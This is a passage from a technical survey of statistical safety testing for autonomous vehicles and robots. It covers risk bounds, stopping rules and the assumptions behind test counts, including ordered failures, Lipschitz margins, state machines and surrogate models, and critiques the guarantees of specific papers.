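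A bound on the risk gives no information about where the failures are. If all scenarios are equally likely in use, the class of all systems with a risk of at most r̄ is closed under permutation of the scenarios, so no order of testing is better than another on average. The class contains both the safe car and the faulty car with its single hidden failure region. Knowing that the risk is at most 1% does not reduce the 3 million failure-free tests needed to show that it is below one in a million.

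The earlier lower bounds also apply inside this class, with a smaller variance. To estimate a risk to within 0.001 when r̄ is 0.01, a method must distinguish a risk of just under 0.8% from one of 1%. If failures are scattered over many scenarios, any method needs roughly 24,000 tests to do this at 95% confidence. Plain random testing needs at most 75,500, so a better method could reduce the number of tests by at most a factor of about three.

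### Bounded weights

Weng, Capito and colleagues (2025), in *Rethink Repeatable Measures of Robot Performance with Statistical Query*, replace r̄ and the divergence with a limit w̄ on the importance weights, so that p(x)/q(x) ≤ w̄ for every scenario. Each weighted outcome then lies between 0 and w̄, and its variance is at most

E_q[φ (p/q)²] = E_p[φ p/q] ≤ w̄ r*

Drawing a fifth of the tests from p, for example, keeps every weight at or below 5.

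The tester can use w̄ and r̄ to set the number of tests in advance. With w̄ = 5, r̄ = 0.01 and τ = 0.001, Bernstein's inequality gives about 381,000 tests at 95% confidence, five times as many as plain random testing. The number is this large because it must also be enough for systems for which q is a poor choice. If q is a good choice for the system under test, the variance may be far smaller, but the tester can't assume this beforehand.

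Weng and colleagues therefore estimate the variance during testing. They use the empirical Bernstein inequality from Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*. Let V̂ be the sample variance of n independent outcomes that lie between 0 and M. In its two-sided form, the inequality states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|r̂ − r*| ≤ √(2V̂ ln(4/δ)/n) + 7M ln(4/δ)/(3(n − 1))

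The last term accounts for rare, large outcomes that the sample may have missed. It prevents the tester from trusting a low sample variance too early, which was the problem with NADE's stopping rule.

In plain random testing, M is 1. If about 1% of tests fail, the right-hand side reaches 0.001 after about 106,000 tests, compared with 75,500 for a tester who knew in advance that r̄ was 0.01. If only 0.1% fail, about 25,000 tests are enough. The accuracy guarantee no longer requires knowing r̄, but a tester still needs it to set a budget, because a system that fails half its tests would need 2.2 million tests.

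Weng and colleagues stop testing as soon as their version of the right-hand side falls below τ′, then round the estimate. When they tried this on NADE with τ′ = 3 × 10⁻⁹, the two exercises in a pair gave identical results in 95 of 100 pairs. The longest exercise was about 1/600 as long as the longest one under the original stopping rule, which would make it around 150 tests.

Another experiment measured how accurately the G1, a humanoid robot made by Unitree, returned its hand to a fixed position. Each exercise took between 598 and 601 tests, and 196 of the 200 exercises matched the reference result. A further experiment scored how well the G1 followed walking commands, from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst). In simulation, 40 exercises using four ways of choosing the commands all gave about 0.47. Plain random testing took up to 650 tests, and one exercise with adaptive importance sampling took 442.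 On the real robot, two exercises a week apart took 240 and 222 tests, and both gave 0.39.

### Do the new guarantees hold?

The empirical results are encouraging, but the stated guarantees have several problems. The last term of the printed stopping rule contains (mw̄)² instead of mw̄, where m is the range of the unweighted outcomes. This must be wrong, because in the hand-positioning test it adds square millimetres to millimetres. That experiment seems to have used the correct version, because it took about 600 tests and the printed rule would have required at least 3,100.

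For NADE, the error has a much larger effect. Weng and colleagues set mw̄ to 0.0001, and squaring it makes the last term 10,000 times smaller. With the correct term, their settings require at least 412,000 tests. They report that the largest value observed was about 3.4 × 10⁻⁷, which would reduce the minimum to about 1,400, still far more than 150. But an observed maximum doesn't prove that larger values are impossible, because a short test could miss a rare scenario with a large weight.

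The variance term can't explain the saving either. NADE's original rule allowed an error of about 5 × 10⁻⁹ at 95% confidence, while the new rule requires 3 × 10⁻⁹ at 99% before rounding. For the same sample variance, the new rule should need about eight times as many tests. The reported 600-fold reduction must therefore have another cause, such as a lower sample variance when testing stopped or a difference in how the two rules were implemented.

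In the rounding step, Weng and colleagues derive the interval width from the probability that two estimates are less than α apart, but a boundary can still fall between two such estimates. They also wrongly assume that agreement is least likely when the estimates are spread evenly over the permitted range. In the hand-positioning test, their formula gives 90% agreement. Even if both estimates were within τ′ of the truth and evenly spread, they would agree only about 65% of the time. If they clustered at the two ends of the range, they would agree about half the time.

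The paper also allows the tester to choose the boundaries by hand, as long as they stay fixed. If one of them is at the true value, about half of all pairs will disagree. The high agreement in the experiments probably means that the estimates varied much less than the inequality allows and that no boundary was very close to the true value.

The random shift from Impagliazzo and colleagues would restore the guarantee but reduce accuracy. With the NADE settings, the intervals would have to be 25 times as wide as τ′ instead of 1.4 times. The total permitted error would rise from 5.14 × 10⁻⁹ to about 4 × 10⁻⁸, which is roughly a quarter of the risk.

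Finally, the theorem as proved doesn't cover Weng and colleagues' stopping rule. The empirical Bernstein inequality holds for a number of tests fixed in advance, but they check it after every test and stop the first time it gives a small enough error. The chance that the inequality fails at one particular n is at most δ, but the chance that it fails at some n among many can be larger. In pass-or-fail testing, early stopping also tends to favour low estimates, because an exercise with unusually few failures has both a low estimated risk and a low sample variance.

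A tester can correct this by checking the inequality only at set points, for example after 1,000 tests, 2,000, 4,000 and so on. Ten checks reach 512,000 tests. If each check uses a tenth of the permitted error probability δ, the chance that any of them fails is at most δ. At 99% confidence, this increases the number of tests needed by about 38%. The tester may also have to continue for up to twice as long as necessary before the next check. For the hand-positioning test, stopping early probably had a small effect, since every exercise ended within a range of four tests.

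Weng and colleagues use a version of the inequality for independent outcomes with different distributions. In adaptive importance sampling, earlier results determine which scenarios come next, so the outcomes are not independent and the proof needs an inequality that allows for dependence.

### When harm has no upper limit

The methods above estimate the probability of failure or another quantity with a known range. A regulator may care more about expected harm, which counts a serious crash more heavily than a scratched bumper. If the harm from one failure has no upper limit, no amount of testing can bound the expected harm for every system.

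A car that never causes harm and a car with a 1 in 100 million chance per run of causing a disaster have a 99% chance of giving the same results in a million plain random tests. If the disaster costs $100 billion, the second car's expected harm is $1,000 per run. Whatever limit on expected harm a tester proposes after a million harmless runs, a sufficiently expensive disaster would push the expected harm above it. More tests don't solve the problem, because the disaster could also be rarer and more expensive.

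Bahadur and Savage (1956) proved a general version of this result in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*. They consider a class of probability distributions in which every distribution has a finite mean, every real number is the mean of some distribution, and any mixture of two distributions is also in the class. If a method produces an interval that contains the true mean with probability at least 1 − δ for every distribution in the class, the interval must also contain any other given number with probability at least 1 − δ, so it is useless for locating the mean.

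The theorem also covers methods that decide during testing when to stop, as long as they are certain to stop eventually. As stated, it requires distributions with negative means, which harm can't have. Chen (2023) presents the theorem in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* to rule out upper bounds for non-negative quantities. The two-car example shows directly why such bounds fail. Lower bounds are still possible, since a tester can cap each harm at $1 million and estimate the average of the capped amounts.

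A bound on the worst risk doesn't bound the expected harm if a failure can do unlimited harm, because even a risk below one in a billion is compatible with any expected harm. The declared class must therefore also limit the harm from a failure. If no failure can do more harm than H, the expected harm is at most r̄H, and the tester can use Hoeffding's or Bernstein's inequality to estimate it more precisely.

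The limit on harm can't come from the test results alone. In the G1 hand-positioning test, Weng and colleagues acknowledged that the displacement was theoretically unbounded, and set the limit at 6 mm because this was well above anything they had observed. But if the robot fell once in 10,000 movements and its hand ended up a metre away, these falls would add 0.1 mm to the average displacement, as much as the whole error they allowed before rounding. There is a 94% chance that 600 tests would include no falls.

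## Guarantees from assumptions about where failures lie

A worst-case risk bound makes no assumption about where failures lie. A tester who can make such an assumption can use one result to determine the outcomes of many untested scenarios. The tester might assume that failures follow an order of difficulty, that safety margins change gradually, that the system has few internal states, or that it resembles models the tester already has.

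The guarantees below all require a scenario to give the same result every time. The legged robot that fell in two of five trials under the same push doesn't meet this condition, so a single pass doesn't show that it would pass the same scenario again.

### Ordered failures

Suppose the engineer from the three-scenario example gives the same guarantee for 1,000 cut-ins, ranked from easiest to hardest. Only 1,001 systems are possible, one for each position of the threshold between passes and failures. The tester starts with a scenario in the middle of the list. A pass means the system also passes every easier scenario, and a failure means it also fails every harder one. The tester then repeats the procedure on the scenarios whose outcomes are still unknown. Ten tests are always enough to find the threshold, because ten pass-or-fail results can distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cases. The tester then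 knows the outcome of every scenario and can calculate r* from p with no sampling error.

A single test can be enough to show that the risk is below a limit. Testers set aside the hardest cut-ins, up to a total probability of one in a million, and run the hardest one that remains. If the car passes, it also passes every easier one, so its risk is at most one in a million.

Ordering also solves the problem of the walking robot with two weak sides, if the tester ranks the pushes from each side separately. Ten tests per side, on pushes between 0 and 8, locate each threshold to within 0.01 and give the risk to within about 3%.

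The assumption that a system that survives one push will survive any weaker push is false for the bipedal robot Cassie, which stayed upright under a sideways push of 20 newtons but fell at 10. A tester who starts at 20 newtons records a pass, assumes Cassie would survive every weaker push, and never tests the 10-newton push that makes it fall. Repeated halving only tests scenarios whose outcome isn't already settled by the assumption and earlier results, so its results can't contradict the assumption even when it is false.

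### Ordering in several variables

With more than one variable, some scenarios have no clear order, for example when one cut-in has a shorter gap and another has a higher closing speed. De Rocquigny proposed a way to bound the risk in such cases in 2009, and Bousquet formalized it in *Accelerated Monte Carlo Estimation of Exceedance Probabilities under Monotonicity Constraints* (2010).

Arrange every variable so that larger values are more dangerous. The monotonicity assumption is that making any variable more dangerous never turns a failure into a pass. A pass therefore clears every scenario that is no more dangerous in any variable, and a failure condemns every scenario that is at least as dangerous in all of them. If A is the set of cleared scenarios and B the set of condemned ones, then

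P(B) ≤ r* ≤ 1 − P(A)

These bounds hold with certainty, whichever tests the tester has run. The sets A and B don't depend on p, so the tester can recalculate the bounds for another city without running the car again.

Bousquet's version of the method starts with a few tests along the diagonal from the safest corner to the most dangerous one. It then draws each new test at random from the scenarios still open, and updates A and B. Bousquet also derives an estimate of the risk that lies between the two bounds. Its theoretical variance is smaller than that of plain random testing with the same number of tests.

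A tester can usually infer much more from a pass than from a failure. Suppose a cut-in has two independent variables, and the system is tested at the 99th percentile of danger in both. A pass implies that the system would also pass every cut-in that is no more dangerous in either variable, which is 0.99², or about 98%, of them. A failure implies only that it would fail those at least as dangerous in both, which is 0.01², or one in 10,000. With 15 independent variables, a pass at the 99th percentile in all of them covers 86% of cut-ins, and a failure covers almost none.

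For two variables, a simple search can bound the risk. It divides each variable into m intervals of equal probability, which makes m² cells, and starts at the grid point where the first variable is mildest and the second most dangerous. After each pass, it makes the first variable one step more dangerous, and after each failure, it makes the second variable one step milder. The search takes at most 2m − 3 tests and leaves at most 2m − 1 cells open. With m = 200, at most 397 tests bring the bounds to within 0.01 of each other, so their midpoint is within 0.005 of the true risk. Random testing needs about 74,000 tests to reach that accuracy, and only with 95% confidence.

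The advantage disappears quickly as the number of variables grows. The same search can take 127 million tests to bring the bounds equally close when it is applied slice by slice to four variables.

Bousquet's main example, a river that may overflow a dike, shows a similar decline. The first version has two uncertain variables, the flow of water and the friction of the river bed, and a flood probability of about 0.28%. The average distance between the bounds was 48% of the true risk after 100 simulations and 5.6% after 1,000. The second version adds the altitude of the river bed at each end, which raises the flood probability to about 1%. After 1,000 simulations, the distance between the bounds was still 300% of the true risk.

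Bousquet's estimate also lost most of its advantage over plain random testing. With two variables and 100 simulations, its standard deviation was 14% of the risk, compared with 190% for random testing. With four variables and 1,000 simulations, the standard deviations were 20% and 31%.

*Computing conservative probabilities of rare events with surrogates* (2024) reports that these bounds have guaranteed the results of safety analyses in some industrial case studies. It also points out that the underlying measurement need not be monotone everywhere, as long as the boundary between passes and failures is.

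### Learning an outer limit for the failures

The bounds above require the probability of a set of scenarios, which is hard to calculate when failures are very rare. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by combining monotonicity with importance sampling.

In the first stage, the tester runs the system on a batch of scenarios, preferably one with many failures. A cross-entropy search can supply the batch, even if its own risk estimate would be too low. The passes determine the cleared region, as in Bousquet's method. Everything outside that region forms an outer set, which must contain every failure if the monotonicity assumption is true. The condemned scenarios form an inner set.

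The second stage estimates the probability of the outer set by importance sampling. This takes no further runs of the system, because the tester already knows which scenarios are in the set. Knowing the set also lets the tester choose q well. The tester finds all the set's "dominating points", each the most likely scenario in one part of the set, and makes q a mixture of distributions centred on them. In the robot example, q covered only one of two such points, so the estimate was too low, with no sign of the error.

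An outer set built directly from the passes has a jagged boundary with far too many dominating points. In a car-following test, Arief and colleagues found 5,644 of them. They train a neural network to separate passes from failures, which gives a smoother boundary with 42 dominating points. The network will make mistakes, so they adjust its threshold until the region it labels safe lies entirely inside the cleared region. Its mistakes can then make the outer set too large but can't leave out a failure.

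The guarantee for this method is weaker than the usual one. An ordinary efficiency certificate requires

P(|r̂ − r*| > ηr*) ≤ δ

with a number of samples that grows no faster than some power of ln(1/r*). If the risk falls from one in a million to one in a trillion, ln(1/r*) only doubles. A method whose cost grows with the square of this logarithm would need four times as many samples, while plain random testing would need a million times as many. The relaxed efficiency certificate keeps the limit on samples but only rules out underestimates:

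P(r̂ < (1 − η)r*) ≤ δ

Arief and colleagues prove that their method meets the relaxed certificate if the failure set is monotone and the learned outer set satisfies some technical conditions. However, a method that always reports a risk of 1 without running any tests also meets it. The theorem requires only a constant number of first-stage runs, however small, so it doesn't guarantee that the upper bound is close to the true risk.

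The bound is tighter when the first-stage runs cover the boundary of the failure set more thoroughly. A separate theorem limits how much too large the outer set can be. One quantity in that limit shrinks roughly as n^(−1/d), where n is the number of first-stage runs and d is the number of variables. With 15 variables, halving this quantity takes about 33,000 times as many runs.

The bounds were fairly close in some experiments. For a random walk with ten steps, the upper bound was at most 2.5 times the true probability. In the two-dimensional problem where the ordinary cross-entropy search missed one of two corners, the new method gave valid upper and lower bounds even though it started from that search's samples. The neural network's upper bound was up to a hundred times closer to the true probability than the one built directly from the passes.

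In the car-following test, Arief and colleagues report that 1,000 simulations, taking about 400 seconds, would be enough to check whether the crash probability is below 10⁻⁸. They estimate plain random testing would take 3.7 months. The 10⁻⁸ claim depends entirely on monotonicity in 15 variables, one for each change in the lead car's throttle. The evidence for monotonicity is a set of plots that vary two of the first five variables at a time and hold the rest constant.

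Arief and colleagues describe the task as close to monotone, but the guarantee needs exact monotonicity. If the car passes a scenario more extreme than one it fails, the method removes that failure from the outer set. This could easily happen during a long run. For example, hard braking by the lead car at the start might slow the car behind it so much that a second hard braking is less dangerous.

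### A limited rate of change

Engineers who don't know which direction is more dangerous can still rely on smoothness, which also makes some testing orders better than others. The test then has to record a margin, such as the closest distance between the two cars. Scale each variable to run from 0 to 1, and measure the distance between two scenarios by their largest difference in any variable. The Lipschitz assumption sets a limit L on how fast the margin m can change:

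|m(x) − m(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

If the system passes a test with margin m, it therefore also passes in every scenario within a distance of m/L. (L and m no longer stand for the loss gap and the number of tests, as they did earlier.)

Suppose L is 20 metres and the car always stays at least one metre from the car ahead. Each test then rules out failure in every scenario within 0.05 of the tested one in each variable, a cube with sides of 0.1. For the three variables of the cut-in, a grid of 10³ = 1,000 tests proves that the car never fails, whatever p is. Six variables need a million tests, and seven need 10 million, more than the 3 million that the zero-failure rule requires to show that the risk is below one in a million. With 15 variables, the grid needs 10¹⁵ tests.

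If the car does fail somewhere, most of the testing effort should go into scenarios near the boundary between passes and failures. *Recursive Estimation of a Failure Probability for a Lipschitz Function* (Bernard, Cohen and colleagues, 2021) does this by dividing the space of scenarios into smaller and smaller cubes. For each cube with sides of length h, the tester runs the scenario at its centre. The margin has to continue below zero for failures, so that it also measures how badly the system failed.

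- If the margin is above Lh/2, the whole cube passes.
- If it is below −Lh/2, the whole cube fails.
- Otherwise the tester splits the cube into 2^d smaller ones and tests each of those.

The probability of the failing cubes is a lower bound on the risk. Adding the probability of the undecided cubes gives an upper bound. The tester can estimate both bounds by sampling from p, without running the system again.

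One of the paper's examples has a single variable, a risk of about 0.0021 and L of about 1.61. The first two tests, at 1/4 and 3/4, rule out failures in the lower half of the range. After eight tests, only the interval from 12/16 to 13/16 is undecided, and the risk must be between 0.0013 and 0.0035. (The paper prints 0.0025 for the upper bound, but its figures add up to 0.0035.) Eight random tests would most likely have found no failures.

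The number of tests also depends on how many scenarios are close calls. Bernard and colleagues assume that the fraction of scenarios with a margin within t of zero is at most Mt, for some constant M. Let C = ML, and let K be the highest density of p. After k rounds of splitting, the upper and lower bounds differ by at most CK/2^k, and the number of tests is at most

2Ck for one variable, or 4C · 2^((d−1)k) for d ≥ 2

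The table shows these limits after ten rounds in the simplest case, where C and K both equal 1. The bounds on the risk are then less than 0.001 apart.

| Variables | Tests at most |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20 |
| 2 | 4,096 |
| 3 | 4.2 million |
| 4 | 4.3 billion |

Plain random testing would estimate the risk equally closely, at 95% confidence, with about 7.7 million tests, regardless of the number of variables. With n tests and d variables, the distance between the bounds shrinks as n^(−1/(d−1)), while the error of plain random testing shrinks as n^(−1/2). The two rates are equal for three variables, and with more variables the error of plain random testing shrinks faster.

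Bernard and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, no method whose bounds hold with certainty can improve on their rate. The argument again compares two systems that give the same test results. The first never fails, but has a margin of zero along one face of the cube of scenarios. If the region next to that face is divided into 2n small cubes, n tests leave at least half of them untested. A second system could fail in part of each untested cube without exceeding the limit on the rate of change. Plain random testing can do better when there are many variables because it accepts a small chance of error.

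The tester doesn't need to know M or K, but does need to know L or an upper limit on it. If the tester's value for L is too low, each passed test appears to clear more scenarios than it does, and a failure between two test points can go unnoticed. A value that is too high is safe but requires more tests. Doubling the value multiplies the number of tests in the simple grid by 2^d, which is about 33,000 for 15 variables.

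Tests can show that L is too low, if two margins differ by more than L allows, but they can't show that it is high enough. For some systems, no value is high enough. For example, if a car applies its emergency brake only when the time to collision is below 1.5 seconds, a tiny change in the cut-in can determine whether it brakes at all, which makes the closest distance jump.

### A limited number of internal states

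Software that moves between distinct modes may have few enough of them to test completely, even though it doesn't have a smooth margin. A finite state machine has a fixed set of internal states. Each input produces an output and moves the machine to its next state. For example, a specification might describe a driving assistant as a finite state machine with four states (following, braking, stopped and handing over to the driver).

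The tester restarts the system, applies a sequence of inputs, and compares the outputs with the specification. *Intrinsic Properties of Complete Test Suites* (2015) gives the standard definition of a complete set of tests, or test suite. A suite is m-complete if every machine with at most m states that doesn't match the specification gives a wrong output on at least one test. A system with at most m states that passes the suite therefore behaves as specified on every possible sequence of inputs, including sequences much longer than any in the suite. If the specification is safe, the risk is zero for any p.

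Tsun Chow published the best-known way to build such a suite, the W-method, in 1978. Each test has three parts:

1. a sequence that takes the specification to one of its states and then through one transition
2. up to e further inputs, in every possible combination, where e is the largest number of extra states the system might have
3. a sequence whose outputs show which state the machine is now in.

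The second part is there because a faulty system may have states that the specification lacks. With at most e extra states, e further inputs are enough to reach any of them from the states that the tester already knows. For a specification with a states and b possible inputs, the suite has at most about

a² · b^(e+1)

tests. With four states and five inputs, that is 80 tests if the system has no extra states and 2,000 if it may have two. With ten extra states, it is 781 million.

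No method can avoid this growth. Suppose a controller with ten possible inputs behaves correctly unless the first six inputs after a restart match a secret code. This controller needs only six more states than a one-state controller that is always correct. There are a million possible codes and each test can try only one, so a complete suite must contain at least a million tests. The secret password in the section on AI models poses the same problem in a much larger system. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (2024) calls the interest in m-complete suites somewhat surprising, because a tester with a black box usually has no sensible way to put a small upper bound m on the number of states.

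The 2024 paper proposes classes of systems that limit how deeply a fault can be hidden instead of how many states there are. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) uses a similar class, in which every state of the system can be reached by following one of a chosen set of known sequences with at most k further inputs. Such classes can contain machines whose number of extra states grows exponentially with k, but they don't always include every machine that a limit on the number of states would allow. In one example with four states and k = 0, the new class leaves out some machines with four states or fewer. The 2024 paper also gives counterexamples in which three prominent ways of generating tests fail to produce complete suites for its new classes.

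Jan Peleska and Wen-ling Huang have extended complete test suites to controllers with continuous inputs, such as speed. They divide the inputs into classes and test representatives of each class. This adds the assumption that the controller treats all inputs in a class alike, but a faulty controller might treat two speeds in the same class differently.

If the limit on the number of states is too low, a faulty system can pass every test in the suite. The limit is easy to exceed, because a single 64-bit counter can take 2⁶⁴ values. A tester who can read the software may be able to show that most of those values don't affect its behaviour, but the test results can't establish this.

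### A known family of vehicles

Testers who can't defend a general rule about failures may still have models of how similar vehicles drive. In *Few-Shot Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles Based on Neighborhood Coverage and Similarity*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) use such surrogate models to choose as few as five tests. They apply the method to cut-ins with two variables, the gap between the cars and how fast it is changing. Their four surrogates are versions of the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for how one car follows another, with settings from conservative to aggressive. Testers can simulate each surrogate in every scenario, so they know its exact crash rate in advance.

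The tester chooses n scenarios and gives each a weight wᵢ, equal to the total nominal probability of all the scenarios that are closer to it than to any other chosen one. The estimated risk is

r̂ = Σ wᵢ φ(xᵢ)

which would be exactly right if every scenario had the same outcome as the nearest tested one. The tester calculates the error of this estimate for each surrogate, then adjusts the n scenarios to make the largest error as small as possible. If the car under test belongs to the family F, its error is at most

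E_max = max over f in F of |r̂_f − r_f|

where r_f is the true risk of system f and r̂_f is its estimate from the chosen scenarios. The family consists of all weighted mixtures of the four surrogates. The error for a mixture is the same weighted average of the four separate errors, so the largest error always occurs at one of the surrogates. The tester therefore has to check only those four.

A real car will probably lie outside the family. Li and colleagues write it as a member of the family plus a deviation Δ, which extends the bound to

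|r̂ − r*| ≤ E_max + |r̂_Δ| + |r_Δ|

Here r_Δ is the deviation's contribution to the true risk, and r̂_Δ is its contribution to the estimate. The tester knows neither. To limit r̂_Δ, Li and colleagues avoid scenarios that represent others with very different outcomes in the surrogates. This may be a good way to choose tests, but it doesn't bound the error. No choice of tests can reduce r_Δ. If a car matches a surrogate except when the sun is low, and none of the tests has a low sun, r̂_Δ is zero and the estimate misses all of r_Δ.

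In a second paper, *Few-Shot Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Scenario Similarity Learning*, Li, He and colleagues (2024) replaced the nearest-scenario rule with a neural network that learns from the surrogates how much each test should count. They tried both versions on three cars outside the family, repeating each exercise 1,000 times. For a car with a crash rate of 0.297%, the table gives the average error as a percentage of that rate.

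| Tests | Scenarios spread evenly | Nearest-scenario weights | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 113% | 38% | 24% |
| 10 | 97% | 36% | 20% |
| 20 | 59% | 28% | 13% |

These errors are small for so few tests, since 20 plain random tests would have only a 6% chance of producing at least one crash of this car. But much of the accuracy comes from the surrogates, whose crash rates range from 0.046% to 0.49%. A tester who ran no tests and reported the middle of that range would be within 10% of this car's true rate, a smaller error than any average error in the table. The tests were more useful for a second car, which had a crash rate of 0.142%. The middle of the range is 89% too high for that car, while ten tests with nearest-scenario weights had an average error of 40%.

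Li and colleagues also checked the error bound on 1,000 members of the family. For ten tests, E_max was 0.0149 percentage points, and every error was below it. This was guaranteed, because the error for a mixture can't exceed the largest error among the four surrogates. The mixtures are not realistic cars, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. An equal mixture of two surrogates crashes half the time in any scenario where exactly one of them crashes. A car that always gives the same result when a scenario is repeated can belong to the family only if its results match those of a single surrogate in every scenario. At most three well-chosen tests would then identify that surrogate, and with it the car's exact risk.

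For the car in the table, the average error with ten learned tests was 0.061 percentage points, about four times E_max. The comparison isn't exact, because the search for those ten scenarios also took the possible deviation into account. All three test cars were versions of the Intelligent Driver Model with different settings, so a car with a different kind of control software could deviate much more.

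### Test counts and the effect of a false assumption

The test counts in this table come from the examples above, so they show how the number of tests needed grows under each assumption, but they aren't all for the same accuracy.

| Assumption | Number of tests | If the assumption is false |
|---|---|---|
| Failures follow one ranking | 10 for 1,000 scenarios | A pass can clear an easier scenario that fails, and repeated halving never reveals it |
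| Failures are ordered in each of several variables | At most 397 for two variables, up to 127 million for four | The upper bound on the risk can be too low, including one from a learned outer set |
| The margin changes no faster than L | At most 4,096 for two variables, 4.3 billion for four | Failures can lie between passing tests, though two very different margins close together may reveal the mistake |
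| The system has at most e extra states | 80 for none, 2,000 for two, 781 million for ten | A faulty system can pass the complete suite |
| The system belongs to a known family | 5 to 20 | The error bound no longer applies, and the estimate can miss all of the additional risk |

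## How to establish that a system belongs to the declared class

If a system's failures follow an order of difficulty, a single test can be enough to bound its risk. But testing whether they follow such an order can take as many runs as the assumption was supposed to save.

### The cost of testing the assumption

Suppose a car has passed a cut-in that limits its risk to one in a million if its failures are ordered. Any easier cut-in that the car fails would violate the ordering, so checking the ordering means searching for failures. By the zero-failure rule, the tester needs about 3 million tests to show that violations have a probability below one in a million, and those tests would establish the same risk limit without assuming the ordering.

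Other assumptions have the same problem. Let η be the nominal probability of the scenarios in which a system breaks an assumption. (Earlier, η was a relative error.) A tester who runs far fewer than 1/η tests will usually miss a violation whose location is unknown, such as the faulty car's single bad cell, and that violation can raise the system's risk by as much as η.

A small violation can do much more damage if it affects a test the tester relies on. Suppose 1,000 cut-ins are ranked by difficulty, and a car fails all of them except the hardest. Changing that one result would make the car's failures ordered. But a tester who assumes they are already ordered and starts with the hardest cut-in will record a pass and conclude that the car never fails.

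Choosing the hard scenarios at random makes this mistake less likely. Suppose the car matches some ordered system except in scenarios with a total probability of 0.0001, and the tester draws two scenarios from the hardest 1%. The chance that both are exceptions is at most (0.0001/0.01)², or one in 10,000. If the car passes both tests and at least one of the scenarios isn't an exception, its risk is at most 1.01%.

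### Testing for monotonicity

Computer scientists call this kind of check property testing. When all scenarios are equally likely, a system is η-far from monotone if at least a fraction η of its results would have to change to make it monotone. The test must accept a monotone system, and reject one that is η-far, with probability at least 2/3 in each case. It may give either answer for a system that is neither.

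*Testing k-Monotonicity* (Canonne, Grigorescu and colleagues, 2016) proves that when scenarios are ranked on a single line, any test that never rejects a monotone system needs on the order of 1/η runs. For d ≥ 3 variables, it lists a known upper limit of order (d/η) ln(d/η) runs, which holds however finely the tester divides each variable. With four variables and an η of 0.01, that is about 2,400 runs, apart from a constant factor. Using monotonicity to bound the risk equally closely could take 127 million runs, so a rough check of the assumption can take far fewer runs than using it. But if η is one in a million, the formula gives about 61 million runs, compared with 3 million for the zero-failure rule.

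The number of variables matters less than the size of the violation. For scenarios described by d yes-or-no features, such as rain or darkness, *Boolean function monotonicity testing requires (almost) $n^{1/2}$ queries* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a test needs nearly √d runs for some fixed η, almost as many as the best known method uses.

The proof by Chen and colleagues builds on an earlier construction that divides the scenarios into many small regions, in each of which one secret feature determines the result. In the monotone version, switching on that feature turns a pass into a failure, and in the other version it does the reverse. To distinguish the two, the tester must change the secret feature without leaving the region, but changing many more than √d features at once almost always leads out of it. The earlier construction left testers a shortcut that needed only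 about d^(1/4) runs, which Chen and colleagues block by nesting regions inside one another.

This standard definition is of little use for rare failures. A system that never fails is monotone, and a system that fails in one scenario in a million differs from it only in those scenarios. The test can therefore accept the failing system wherever its failures lie. *Relative-error monotonicity testing* (Chen, De and colleagues, 2024) instead divides the number of results that would have to change to make the system monotone by the number of failures.

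A tester can check for monotonicity by choosing a failing scenario at random, making one feature more dangerous, and checking that the system still fails. If k features of a failing scenario are still in their safe setting, monotonicity implies that all 2^k of its more dangerous versions fail too. With N failing scenarios in total, k can therefore be at most log₂ N, which limits how many changes the tester has to try. If at least a fraction η of the failures would have to change for the system to be monotone, each check finds a violation with probability at least η/(2 log₂ N).

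With 50 features, a risk of one in a million and an η of 0.1, log₂ N is about 30. A 95% chance of finding a violation then takes about 1,800 random failures. Plain random testing needs 1.8 billion runs to produce that many. Those failures are already enough to estimate the risk to within 5% without assuming monotonicity. The method needs a random sample of all failures, so failures from a targeted search can't be used.

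Testing whether a safety margin obeys a limit on how fast it changes also takes many runs. *Property Testing on Product Distributions* (2014) gives a method that takes 100·d·log(n)/η runs when each of d variables has n possible values. For three variables with 1,000 values each and an η of 0.01, that is more than 200,000 runs. In the earlier cut-in example, a tester who could rely on the limit needed only 1,000 runs to prove that the car never fails. The factor of 100 may be larger than necessary, but *An optimal lower bound for monotonicity testing over hypergrids* (2013) shows that any method needs at least on the order of d·log(n)/η runs for the related problem of testing whether a many-valued margin is monotone.

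These methods also assume that the variables are independent. *Downsampling for Testing and Learning in Product Distributions* (2020) extends monotonicity testing to continuous variables with unknown distributions, but still requires independence. In real traffic, the gap a driver leaves when cutting in probably depends on speed.

A tester could instead declare a broader class that is easier to defend. Canonne and colleagues study k-monotone systems. If such a system passes the easiest scenarios, its results may change at most k times as scenarios become harder. With k = 2, a robot may pass weak pushes, fail medium ones and pass strong ones, as Cassie seemed to do. But this class also contains every system that fails in one narrow band and passes everywhere else. Finding such a band takes about as many runs as finding any other hidden failure region.

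### Are autopilots rational and determinate?

Tests can still reveal common violations. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) looked for them in eight openly available autopilots. They call an autopilot rational if passing a critical test implies passing every less critical one. One test is less critical than another if every way of driving that is safe in the more critical test would also be safe in the less critical one.

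In Li and colleagues' simulated tests, the car has to cross or join the path of a vehicle that has priority and is approaching at the speed limit. Another vehicle is stationary further along the car's route. The car can wait or go, and moving either of the other vehicles further away makes the test less critical. They use the car's acceleration and braking to estimate the shortest distances at which it could go safely, then run tests around those values. The tests cover two kinds of intersection, a merge and a lane change.

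For each type of scenario, the table shows the share of tests that an autopilot failed after passing a more critical one.

| Autopilot | Design | Irrational safety failures |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Modular | 3.9% (lane change) |
| Autoware | Modular | None found |
| Carla | Modular | None found |
| LGSVL | Modular | None found |
| InterFuser | End-to-end AI | 1.7% (merge), 3.8% (lane change) |
| MILE | End-to-end AI | 7.3% (traffic lights) |
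| Transfuser | End-to-end AI | 4.2% (merge) |
| LMDrive | End-to-end AI | 4.9% (merge) |

These percentages show that five of the eight autopilots don't belong to the class of rational systems. The other three may still have violations that the tests missed. The percentages aren't estimates of η in ordinary traffic, because Li and colleagues chose the tests themselves.

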